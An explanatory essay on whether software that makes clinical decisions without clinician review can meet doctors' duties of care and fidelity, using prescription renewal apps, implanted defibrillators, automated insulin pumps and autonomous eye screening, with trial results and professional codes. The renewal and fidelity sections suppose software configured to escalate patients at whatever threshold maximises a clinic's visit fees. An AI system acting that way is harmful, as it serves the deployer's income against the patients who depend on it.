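# Automated clinical decisions without a clinician, and the duties of care and fidelity owed to patients

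## What clinicians owe patients, and what changes when software decides

An autonomous clinical decision is one about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or access to care that takes effect before any clinician has reviewed it. Software already makes some of these decisions. Implanted defibrillators deliver shocks without waiting for a cardiologist, some tests report diabetic eye disease from images no eye doctor has looked at, and companies in Utah are trying out software that prescribes. Clinicians who make such decisions themselves have long owed patients a duty of care, which is to treat them with the skill and attention of a competent professional, and a duty of fidelity, which is to act for the patient rather than for themselves, an employer or a payer. They also answer for their mistakes to the patient, to a licensing board and sometimes to a court. The people who wrote down these obligations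 assumed that a person would make the decision. Doctors' associations and philosophers have begun to take differing positions on whether anyone can still meet these obligations when software decides.

### One prescription, renewed by a doctor and then by software

Suppose a woman of 41 has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for three years. Two days before her tablets run out, she phones her clinic for another ninety days' supply. Her doctor sees from her record that her last blood-pressure reading was fine, but that her last blood test for kidney function and potassium, both of which lisinopril can affect, was nineteen months ago. He calls her back for perhaps five minutes and asks about dizziness, cough, new medicines and pregnancy, since the drug can harm a fetus. She tells him she takes ibuprofen most days for a bad knee. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with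 lisinopril, strain the kidneys, so he renews for thirty days instead of ninety, orders the blood test, suggests something else for the knee and writes it all down.

Almost everything he owed her in those five minutes is in the *International Code of Medical Ethics* (1949, last revised in 2022) of the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations. Care has to be competent, timely and compassionate, so he had to ask the right questions and get back to her before Saturday. He had to use his own professional judgement and get her informed consent to what he proposed. If her kidneys had presented a problem beyond his ability, he would have had to consult a colleague or refer her to one. Because he treated her by telephone, he had to make sure that a call was enough and tell her about the limits of care at a distance. He had to keep an accurate record. If the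 clinic earns a fee for each visit, he could not base his decision about whether she should come in on that fee. The code also makes physicians responsible for their individual medical decisions, so he remained responsible for this one afterwards.

The clinic might instead use software to handle the renewal. The woman types her request into an app at eleven at night. The program reads her pharmacy record, shows her a fixed list of questions, checks her answers against a list of exclusions and sends ninety days of tablets to the pharmacy. No clinician sees the request. In some respects she is better off, because she has her tablets within minutes, the pregnancy question always appears, and the record is complete. But the program could catch the ibuprofen only if the developer, the company that builds the software, had included over-the-counter painkillers in the questions, perhaps a year earlier.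 Whether the old blood test stopped the renewal depends on a setting chosen by the deployer, which is the clinic, hospital, insurer or company that uses the software on patients and sets its instructions. The counterpart to the doctor's duty to refer is escalation, in which the software hands a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. Somebody set the threshold for that in advance too. If the clinic's managers set it low because escalated patients pay for a visit, nobody is there that night to object.

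When software decides, other people have already done the work of meeting the duties of care and fidelity. They did it for patients in general, and most of them have never made the promises a doctor makes.

### Whom the doctor serves

In the WMA's *Declaration of Geneva* (1948, last amended in 2017), doctors pledge to make the patient's health and well-being their first consideration, which is a short statement of the duty of fidelity. They also promise to follow good medical practice. This is close to what lawyers call the standard of care, the level of skill and attention against which a court or licensing board measures a decision.

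American doctors also have rules from the American Medical Association (AMA), their national professional body. The preamble to the AMA's *Principles of Medical Ethics* states that doctors are responsible first and foremost to patients, and also to society, other health professionals and themselves. It describes the Principles as standards of conduct, not laws, so breaking one is not in itself illegal. Principle VIII, reprinted in Elite Learning's *Wisconsin Physician Ebook Continuing Education*, requires a doctor caring for a patient to regard responsibility to that patient as paramount.

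The AMA's opinions interpret the Principles, and one of them, *11.2.2 Conflicts of Interest in Patient Care* (2022), forbids doctors from ever putting their own finances above their patients' welfare. It condemns wilfully excessive or inadequate treatment. It covers the hospital's gain as well as the doctor's, and gives patient welfare priority when the two conflict with it. For the woman with the lisinopril, this rules out both a needless paid visit and skipping a necessary blood test to save the clinic money.

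Many doctors are hospital employees. In its policy for employed doctors, the AMA acknowledges that they owe their employer a duty of loyalty and that divided loyalty can create incentives to treat too much or too little, the Star Tribune reported. The patient still comes first when interests conflict. The AMA also expects doctors to check a contract for such conflicts before signing it.

Doctors may still consider cost. The WMA wants them to be prudent stewards of shared resources, and the AMA's *Code of Medical Ethics Chapter 11* (2019) also has an opinion on stewardship, but it starts from the doctor's primary obligation to individual patients. A doctor can decline to order a pointless blood test without breaching fidelity, but declining to order a useful one because the clinic keeps the savings is a breach.

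The law calls someone in the doctor's position a fiduciary, meaning a person who must put another's interests first because the other depends on them. The woman cannot check for herself whether ninety days of lisinopril is safe for her, which is the kind of dependence that fiduciary duties are meant to address.

### The engineer's faithful agent

People who write about the ethics of automated medicine sometimes borrow the phrases "hold paramount" and "faithful agent" from engineering codes. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, requires engineers to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public, and to act as faithful agents or trustees for each employer or client. The word "paramount" also appears in the AMA's Principle VIII, but there it refers to a doctor's responsibility to an individual patient. Doctors also owe their fidelity to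 that patient, whereas engineers owe theirs to whoever is paying for the work.

Software can satisfy the engineering code while violating the medical one. Suppose a hospital commissions the renewal software and asks its engineers to send every patient who has not had an appointment for six months to a paid visit. The engineers make sure that nobody goes without tablets in the meantime. By their own code they have behaved well, because the public is safe and the client has what it asked for. But if there is no medical reason for the visits and the hospital only wants the fees, a doctor who did the same thing by hand would breach Opinion 11.2.2.

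The engineering code would require engineers to object to software that damaged kidneys, because it would endanger public safety, but not to conduct that is safe enough but disloyal to patients. Its coverage may be even narrower in practice, since few programmers hold an engineering licence or belong to a society that could discipline them. When a doctor handled the renewals, an instruction from management had to pass through someone who was bound to refuse it if it ran against medical considerations. A setting in the software reaches the patient without passing through anyone who has that duty.

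### From advice to action with no review

How much software decides is a matter of degree. The same renewal could happen in any of these ways:

| Level | What happens to the renewal | When a clinician looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The software suggests renewing; the doctor writes the prescription | Before it takes effect |
| Action with a right of veto | The software queues the prescription and sends it at six o'clock unless a doctor stops it | Before it takes effect, if anyone opens the queue |
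| Action with later review | The software sends the prescription; a doctor checks it the following week | After it takes effect |
| Action with no review | The software sends the prescription | Never, unless something goes wrong |

Software makes an autonomous clinical decision when it acts with no review or with review only afterwards, but not when it only advises. Software that acts unless a clinician vetoes it in time is harder to classify, because the answer depends on staffing rather than on the software's design. If a doctor reads the queue before the deadline, a clinician has reviewed the renewal, but if the doctor is busy and time runs out, the same software has made an autonomous decision.

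In their preprint *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) use the common distinction between a human "in the loop", who participates in the decision, and a human "on the loop", who supervises. They think the choice between the two should depend on the technology's reliability and risk, and they expect workflows with no professional involved to be wrong for many parts of healthcare.

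Having software advise and a clinician decide is also less safe than it looks. A doctor who approves two hundred suggested renewals in an hour has given nominal sign-off, meaning approval by a clinician who lacks the time, information or power to change the decision. Attentive doctors can also make mistakes. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rosenbacke and colleagues showing that clinicians tended to accept software's agreement with their first assessment uncritically. This led to errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the software each were. The range is too wide to rely on any particular figure, but the finding counts against treating a clinician's presence as a safeguard in itself.

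Professional bodies have tried to say where on this scale medicine should stop. The WMA's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), which replaced a 2019 statement, appears to allow only advice and a veto that someone actually exercises. Its "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they influence clinical care. Yet the preamble accepts that AI may work independently in specific, well-defined tasks as long as humans remain accountable. The statement does not list these tasks, so both supporters and opponents of automating a clinic's renewals could quote it.

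The American College of Physicians (ACP), the professional body for specialists in internal medicine, has been clearer in a position paper on the ethics of AI in medical practice, announced on 31 August 2026 (ACP, 2026). According to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the college wants autonomous AI to be rare, to be limited to low-risk, low-complexity decisions, and always to allow a clinician to be brought in. Renewing a long-standing drug for a stable patient is probably the kind of decision the college has in mind. But as the ibuprofen case shows, a decision can look low-risk and simple at first and stop being so halfway through the questions.

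### Can anyone owe a duty through software?

One argument for never letting software do more than advise, however well it performs, is that the duties of care and fidelity bind only persons. Software is not a person, so it cannot discharge those duties, and a decision it makes alone leaves the patient without something she had a right to.

The premises are hard to dispute. The WMA addresses its code to physicians and only encourages others in healthcare to adopt it. European treaty law raises the same difficulty, because Article 4 of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine, concerns care by health professionals who are subject to professional standards. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* leaves open whether a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency could be a "person" performing a "medical act", but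 it warns that reducing professional oversight to make room for AI could violate the article.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues follow Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher who held that medicine has an internal morality, meaning that its obligations come from its purpose, the good of the sick person. A clinician takes on these obligations through what Pellegrino called the act of profession, a public commitment to use medical knowledge for the patient's healing. On his account, a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that AI systems do none of these things and that bigger datasets will not change this. If so, AI systems cannot make or keep the commitment that a clinician makes to patients.

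The last step of the argument does not follow, because people may still have discharged a duty that software cannot. A hospital pharmacist who programs an infusion pump to block a tenfold overdose has looked after patients she will never meet, even though the pump owed them nothing. In the same way, the people who choose the renewal software, configure its exclusions and monitor its results can discharge their duties to the woman with the app before and after the decision instead of during it.

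This reply has some support from inside medical ethics. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that a doctor's freedom to decide matters only as a means to the patient's health and well-being, with respect for the patient's own wishes. If a technology serves those ends better, limiting the doctor's freedom can be legitimate, and using the technology may even be morally required. They were writing about software that supports a doctor, and they conclude that its designers should preserve the doctor's autonomy, so they might well reject software that replaces the doctor. But their premise seems to allow such software. If the doctor's judgement matters because of what it does for the patient, then when a renewal goes better without that judgement, nothing the doctor's autonomy was meant to protect has been lost.

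When software makes clinical decisions without a clinician, somebody still has to accept a duty to the patients and have enough information and authority to change the software when it serves them badly. Under an AMA rule for a similar situation, employed doctors who supervise practitioners other than physicians must put the patient's best interest first, even if this puts them at odds with their employer or the person they supervise. A doctor could supervise software on the same terms, but the comparison is imperfect. Software lacks the conscience and professional duties of a nurse practitioner, who can phone someone when a case looks odd, so more of the burden falls on the supervisor.

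A harder problem is that the WMA's code refers to individual medical decisions, while the people who configure software decide policies. A doctor who approved a rule allowing renewals on blood tests up to two years old thought about patients with old blood tests, but not about this woman. Defenders of automation can point out that guidelines and standing orders already work this way. That seems a good enough answer when the relevant facts fit on a list, but it gets weaker as they become harder to list.

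The professional bodies haven't settled who these people are either. The WMA says that final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy must always lie with the physician, but the same statement says that accountability should be shared in proportion to each party's role in design, deployment and use. If no physician saw the renewal, and everyone else can say their part in it was small, there will probably be an accountability gap, where nobody can fairly or practically hold any person or organisation responsible for a harm.

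The argument from personhood therefore does not prove that automation must breach the duties of care and fidelity. But it does mean that whoever deploys the software has the burden of naming the people who are fulfilling those duties.

### The relationship as part of care

Another objection would apply even if all those people existed and did their jobs well. The objection is that care includes a relationship between two people, and that no arrangement of software and supervisors provides one.

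According to Kao (2025), in *What Makes a Good Physician?*, patients ordinarily expect skill and judgement from their physicians, as well as comfort given with compassion and empathy. The WMA's code includes "compassionate" alongside "competent" in its statement of the doctor's primary duty, and says doctors who treat remotely should aim for direct, personal contact wherever medically appropriate. The relationship is therefore already part of the duty of care as doctors define it. RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) lists four positions from the American College of Physicians, the first of which is that the patient-physician relationship is the core of health care and that AI must support it and not weaken it. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the college's paper holds that AI cannot be accountable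 to patients, appreciate their values over time or form a therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and clinician.

Pellegrino thought that a clinician has to work out what can be wrong, what can be done about it, and then what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that software helps with the first two, but they deny that it has the practical wisdom about one person's values and circumstances that the third requires. They add that a suffering person calls for a response from someone able to perceive the suffering, and that delegating this response to AI could count as negligence because it leaves the patient with nobody to whom she can entrust her vulnerability. In their view, greater accuracy would not solve these problems, and it gives clinicians a duty to consult the software but not to defer to it.

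Taken alone, this doesn't weigh very heavily against automating a lisinopril renewal. A five-minute phone call is a fairly thin relationship, and some renewals surely get only a quick check. If software took them over, doctors might have more time for patients who need to talk, a benefit that Omeljančiuk and colleagues also consider possible. Still, a call could reveal problems that would be difficult to detect through the app. Suppose the woman has been taking half her tablets because she hates the idea of being on medication at 41. A doctor who has known her for three years may hear her hesitate when he asks how she is getting on, even if she would tap "no" in response to the app's question about missed doses.

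The relational objection grows stronger as more tasks are automated. The renewal, the eye test and the booking of the next appointment may each be low-risk, but a patient could still go two years without speaking to anyone who knows her. No trial of a single product would detect that loss, and there is little evidence on how patients would feel about it. According to epocrates, nearly 60% of Americans in survey data cited by the college's paper worried that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians, but that general worry reveals little about how they would feel about a routine renewal at eleven at night. Despite the objection, the college leaves room for rare autonomous decisions. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would have clinicians keep authority over what the software proposes in each case, which seems to rule out even those rare decisions.

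### Care, fidelity and answerability

Whether a particular piece of software has wronged a particular patient depends on three things that arguments this general cannot establish: whether the care was good enough, whose interests the software served, and who answered for the result.

Whether software meets the duty of care depends on how its decisions compare, across all cases, with what a competent clinician would have done with the same requests. A prescription renewal program that catches every pregnancy but misses all ibuprofen use might do better or worse than the average doctor, depending on how often each occurs and how much harm results from missing it.

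Fidelity is harder to observe, because software that serves someone else's interests can look the same to patients as software that serves theirs. It helps to find out the algorithm's objective, which is the quantity the developer built it to maximise or minimise, and who chose it. Two renewal programs may show patients identical questions and differ only in when they escalate. One may escalate when kidney damage becomes a serious risk, and the other at the threshold that earns the clinic the most from visits.

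Answerability requires someone identifiable who had the power to prevent the harm, whom the patient can reach, and who faces a consequence when the software fails, such as paying compensation, losing a licence or having to fix the program. Accuracy, fidelity and answerability do not guarantee one another. Software could be more accurate than the doctor it replaced but tuned to the clinic's income, or it could serve patients faithfully for years without anyone being responsible when it harms one of them.

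## Implanted defibrillators and automated insulin pumps

Surgeons in Baltimore first implanted a defibrillator in a patient in 1980, and such devices have delivered shocks without anyone's approval ever since. Automated insulin pumps are newer and can change a patient's dose every few minutes. No clinician reviews the shock or the dose, yet hardly anyone argues that either device breaches a duty to the patient. This seems to be because a clinician has already made the important choices for that individual patient.

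### From heartbeat to shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device, usually implanted under the skin below the collarbone, with a wire leading into the heart. It treats ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and ventricular fibrillation, in which those chambers quiver and pump almost no blood. A person in ventricular fibrillation loses consciousness within seconds and, without a shock, usually dies within minutes.

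The ICD times the gap between heartbeats. A gap of 370 milliseconds, for example, means about 162 beats a minute. If the gaps stay shorter than a programmed limit for a programmed time, the device has to classify the rhythm, because a heart can also race during exercise or because of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers. Algorithms called discriminators may compare the timing of the upper and lower chambers, or compare the shape of each beat's electrical signal with a stored sample of the patient's normal beats. If the device still classifies the rhythm as ventricular, it can first try antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, rapid impulses that may stop the fast rhythm without pain. If that fails, or if the rhythm is too fast to delay a shock, the device charges a capacitor and delivers one. It then checks the rhythm again and repeats the treatment if necessary.

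The cardiologist chooses the rate limit, the waiting time, the pacing and the discriminators. Researchers have also adjusted these settings to prevent unnecessary shocks, according to the review *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients*. The manufacturer fixes the maximum energy of a shock and the maximum number of shocks in one episode. Whatever the settings, the device can only pace, shock or do nothing.

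An ICD can give an unnecessary shock even when its settings are sensible. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, a 2019 review, reproduces a recording from a patient whose limit was set at 370 milliseconds because of an earlier ventricular tachycardia at that rate. The patient's heart later reached the same rate in atrial fibrillation, the discriminators misclassified the rhythm, and the ICD gave a shock that the patient did not need. Such shocks are painful and can cause anxiety. They can also set off a dangerous rhythm, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*.

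### MADIT-RIT and the choice of settings

Doctors at first programmed ICDs to treat as quickly as possible. MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial published in 2012, tested whether they should wait. It assigned 1,500 patients, who had an ICD because they were at risk of a fatal rhythm, to one of these programmes:

| Programme | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
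| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, patients on the high-rate programme had a first inappropriate treatment, meaning pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not need it, at about a fifth of the rate of patients on the conventional programme (hazard ratio 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34). The delayed programme reduced the rate almost as much (0.24, 0.15 to 0.40). Deaths from any cause also fell, with a hazard ratio of 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) for the high-rate programme and 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02) for the delayed one.

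The result on inappropriate treatment is strong, but the result on deaths is less certain because the confidence intervals are wide and the one for the delayed programme includes no effect. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the findings hypothesis-generating. It also noted that patients received fewer appropriate treatments without doing worse, which suggests that many slower tachycardias stop on their own. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the trial.

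In an editorial published with the results, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to adopt the principle of "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy" (Stuart, *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*). He accepted that this would leave some important arrhythmias undetected, because he expected patients as a group to live longer. Software cannot determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile for a particular patient, so the patient's cardiologist has to decide before an emergency.

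The MADIT-RIT settings are now ordinary practice. According to the 2019 review of inappropriate shocks, it is reasonable to use either MADIT-RIT programme or the settings from another trial, ADVANCE III, and *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* (2026) still cites MADIT-RIT as an example of modern programming. A doctor who chose conventional settings in 2011 was probably meeting the standard of care, but one who left them in place today without a reason specific to the patient might not be. A clinician can therefore fulfil the duty of care in advance, but has to revisit the decision when the evidence or the patient's condition changes.

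### From glucose reading to dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can drive glucose so low that the person passes out. An automated system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump through a control algorithm. One widely used algorithm is Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care.

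Every five minutes, Control-IQ uses the sensor's readings to predict the patient's glucose half an hour ahead. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Impact of Treatment Values on Control-IQ Technology*, the pump then increases, maintains, decreases or stops the background flow of insulin. It increases the flow if it predicts a level above 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Above a predicted 180, it can also give a correction bolus, a single larger dose, at most once an hour. This bolus is 60% of the full calculated correction. According to *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, the pump returns to the patient's programmed background rate if the sensor signal disappears for twenty minutes.

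The clinician and patient set the background rate of insulin, the carbohydrate ratio (how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers) and the correction factor (how far one unit lowers glucose). They can't change the glucose target or the five hours for which the algorithm assumes a dose stays active, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement from two diabetes societies. They can only switch to preset modes for sleep and exercise. NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026), a guide from a Scottish health board, recommends adjusting the correction factor first when in doubt, because a lower number strengthens the corrections and lets the algorithm vary the background rate more.

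Other manufacturers set different limits. In a July comparison by ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, one system can give automatic corrections as often as every five minutes, and another gives none but can raise the background flow of insulin to four times its usual rate. Control-IQ users still enter the carbohydrates they are about to eat.

### The 2019 trial of closed-loop insulin

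Brown, Kovatchev, Beck and colleagues (2019) tested the Control-IQ closed-loop system at seven American university centres. They enrolled 168 people aged 14 to 71 who had type 1 diabetes and had used insulin for at least a year, and randomly assigned 112 to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor with no automatic link between them. The trial lasted 26 weeks, and its main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

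The share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 more hours a day in range. The closed-loop group also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, so the improvement did not come simply from giving more insulin and causing more lows. The benefit was greatest just before dawn, when most patients are asleep and cannot correct their glucose themselves.

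Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One closed-loop patient developed ketoacidosis after the tubing that carries insulin under the skin failed. The closed-loop group had 17 reported adverse events against 2 in the control group. Brown and colleagues thought the difference might reflect stricter reporting rules for an experimental device. Partway through the trial, they discovered a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a mistaken bolus. They suspended automation for 33 patients for up to four weeks, until an update was ready, and no serious harm resulted.

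The patients were not typical, since 79% already used a pump, and they were well supported, with training, four follow-up visits and five phone calls. Several of the researchers had received funding from Tandem, although a federal institute paid for the trial. Later evidence makes it less likely that the result depended on these conditions. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found a gain of 11.75 percentage points. In Tandem's records, more than 9,000 users gained over 10 points and kept the gain for a year, though the analysis included only people who wore their sensors consistently.

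### Current guidelines and recalls

Guidelines now go well beyond the 2019 trial. In its 2026 Standards of Care, the American Diabetes Association removed prerequisites for starting automated insulin delivery. According to Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*, the association now calls it "the preferred insulin delivery system" for everyone with type 1 diabetes and for many people with type 2. Even if a doctor could personally review every dose, insisting on doing so would now mean giving worse care than the guidelines recommend.

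The devices still fail. In February 2025 Tandem found that a new version of its software could misread the glucose trend when the sensor's signal dropped out, and give too much or too little insulin. The company told users to turn the automation off at once. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), a notice from the American device regulator, lists only 63 affected units. A less serious recall that August covered 122,958 units, after Tandem found that its software could give an unexpected correction bolus with one type of sensor, according to a copy of the notice from RegDataLab (2025).

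A more recent recall involved a physical defect rather than software. In 2026 Insulet, another manufacturer, warned that some of its Omnipod pumps had small tears in the tubing and could leak insulin. The leaks could occur without triggering an alert, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*. Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries and no deaths by 20 May.

### Why few people see a breach

For each shock or dose, the patient can name the clinician who decided they needed the device, explained it, obtained their consent, chose the settings and arranged the follow-up. The duty of care applies to all of these acts, and a court or licensing board could examine each of them. Much can depend on them, since patients' outcomes in MADIT-RIT differed according to the settings that doctors had entered in advance.

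Fidelity is also easier to establish for these devices than for most software. Neither device bases its decisions on what anyone earns from a shock or a dose. Control-IQ is designed to keep glucose within a range that is good for the patient. Money matters earlier, when a clinician, who owes the patient fidelity, recommends an expensive device.

The power to intervene matters less to patients' acceptance of these devices than one might expect. Someone with a pump can eat sugar, give an extra dose or switch the automation off, but someone with an ICD can do almost nothing in the seconds before a shock. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes letting conscious patients confirm or delay treatment through a phone app, but this is only a concept. People accept ICDs anyway, probably because the alternative to an automatic shock is no shock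 at all, rather than a cardiologist's decision.

The settings a clinician chooses in advance cannot prevent every failure. A better correction factor would not have prevented the 2025 software defects, so the developer must answer for the code and the clinician for the prescription. But patients had a safe fallback when the automation failed. In the 2019 trial and the February 2025 recall, patients who switched off Control-IQ went back to the background doses already programmed for them.

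### Patients whom no clinician has assessed

A clinician does not always need to have assessed the patient first. Automated defibrillators in railway stations treat strangers. A bystander attaches the pads, the device analyses the rhythm, and some models deliver the shock without anyone pressing a button. These devices can be used without a prior assessment because the rhythm alone is enough to identify the problem, and a person in fibrillation will die without treatment.

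Unlike an insulin pump, software that interprets an open-ended history has to work out what is wrong with the patient. Suppose a man tells a clinic's app that he has been tired and thirsty for a month. He may have diabetes, or he may be taking a drug that makes him urinate more, or sleeping badly in a hot flat. The app also has to work out what else to ask and whether he has left something out. If it gets this wrong, it has no sensor reading five minutes later that would let it correct the mistake. The man may go to another clinic, and the first one may never find out.

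Developers can restrict such software to a short list of drugs and require escalation for certain symptoms. Device makers set similar limits. An older version of Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem t:slim X2 User manual* ruled out Control-IQ for children under six, people weighing less than 25 kilograms and people who needed less than 10 units of insulin a day. A clinician prescribing the pump could check all three criteria. An app that has only the patient's answers can apply the same kind of rule but can't verify the answers.

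Someone has to establish that a patient belongs to the group for which standard settings work. This is true even if, as defenders of such software could argue, ICD settings are often standard rules too, since many patients presumably get one of the programmes from a trial. In MADIT-RIT and the 2019 insulin trial, clinicians had identified suitable patients before enrolment. Every patient in MADIT-RIT already had a medical reason for an ICD, and every patient in the insulin trial had a diagnosis of type 1 diabetes. Neither trial tested whether software could have identified these patients.

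## Image tests that decide alone: diabetic eye disease and skin cancer

LumineticsCore, an eye test that the FDA first cleared in 2018 as IDx-DR, checks people with diabetes for damage to the retina. In England, a program called DERM checks skin lesions that a family doctor has referred as possible cancer. Both use software to read medical images, and a patient with a clear result from either need not see a specialist. But many people who take the eye test would otherwise have had no examination, while the patients DERM discharges were already due to see a dermatologist.

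### How the eye test reaches a result

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy, and treatment works best early. Yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

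In a primary care clinic, a member of staff with about four hours' training takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are sharp and well exposed and show the right area. Under the trial protocol, if three attempts failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. If those attempts also failed, the software reported that the images were not good enough and gave no result for the disease.

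When the photographs are good enough, separate detectors search them for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits called exudates, the same signs eye doctors use. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result. Patients with "more than mild" retinopathy should see an eye specialist, and those with a negative result should repeat the test in a year, as the law firm Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) explains. The software uses only the photographs, according to the text of a later clearance reproduced on Innolitics' website, so someone at the clinic still has to ask whether the patient's sight has changed.

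*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes the test as a way to choose whom to refer, not as a final diagnosis. That is fair for a positive result, which a specialist will check if the patient attends the appointment. But nobody checks a negative result, and the primary care doctor who receives it may not feel able to examine a retina. For these patients, the software has made an autonomous clinical decision.

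### The trial behind the FDA's decision

Abràmoff and colleagues recruited 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the researchers excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. The staff who took the images for the software had never photographed an eye before. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, along with scans that show swelling at the centre of the retina. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results. Of the 900 adults, 819 had both a full grade and a result from the software.

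Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears, was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The software gave a result for 96.1% of the people whom the experts could grade, although nearly a quarter needed the eye drops first.

IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff founded the company. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from it until the data were final, which makes tampering unlikely. The estimated sensitivity beat the target of 85%, but its confidence interval extends below 85%, and the trial formally ruled out only a sensitivity below 75%. Another 40 people lacked a complete expert grade. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

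A test that works alone and misses one case in eight may still miss fewer than a specialist would. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined patients with an ophthalmoscope found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases against the same grading standard. The comparison is rough because the patients were different, but it suggests that the standard of care for the software should not be a perfect specialist.

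### What happens to 1,000 patients

In the trial, 198 of the 819 people had more than mild disease. The paper prints this as 23.8%, but it is 24.2%. Applied to 1,000 patients with usable photographs, that rate and the trial's main accuracy figures give these results:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 211 | 70 (false alarms) | 281 |
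| Software clears the patient | 31 (missed cases) | 688 | 719 |
| Total | 242 | 758 | 1,000 |

One referral in four is a false alarm, and the patient makes an unnecessary visit to a specialist. About one all-clear in 23 is wrong. Most of the 31 patients wrongly cleared would probably have moderate disease, because in the trial the software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It flagged 47 of 51 when the count included people whose swelling showed only on the scans. Moderate disease is still a reason for more frequent check-ups, but these patients would be told to return in a year.

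The trial's disease rate is higher than an ordinary clinic would see, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes partway through. Among the 500 people they recruited without that step, 97 had the disease. At that rate, the test would find 169 cases in 1,000 patients, miss 25 and raise 75 false alarms.

Results from routine care are less consistent. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes a test of IDx-DR on images from a Dutch diabetes service. Its sensitivity for disease needing referral was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another, and it found only about 62% to 64% of the cases that threatened sight. Even under the stricter scheme, 97% of its negative results were correct. Because most of the patients had no disease, this figure could be high even though the test missed about a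 third of cases.

### Getting an examination at all

For a patient who never goes to an eye doctor, whether the test happens matters more than how accurate it is. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, ACCESS, of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. They were assigned either to the software's test during a visit to their diabetes clinic, or to a referral to an eye care provider with a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. All 81 in the first group completed an examination. In the second group, 18 of 82 (22%) did so within six months.

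A figure of 100% is unsurprising when the camera is on site and the patient is already there, but clinics would use the test the same way, so the advantage is real.

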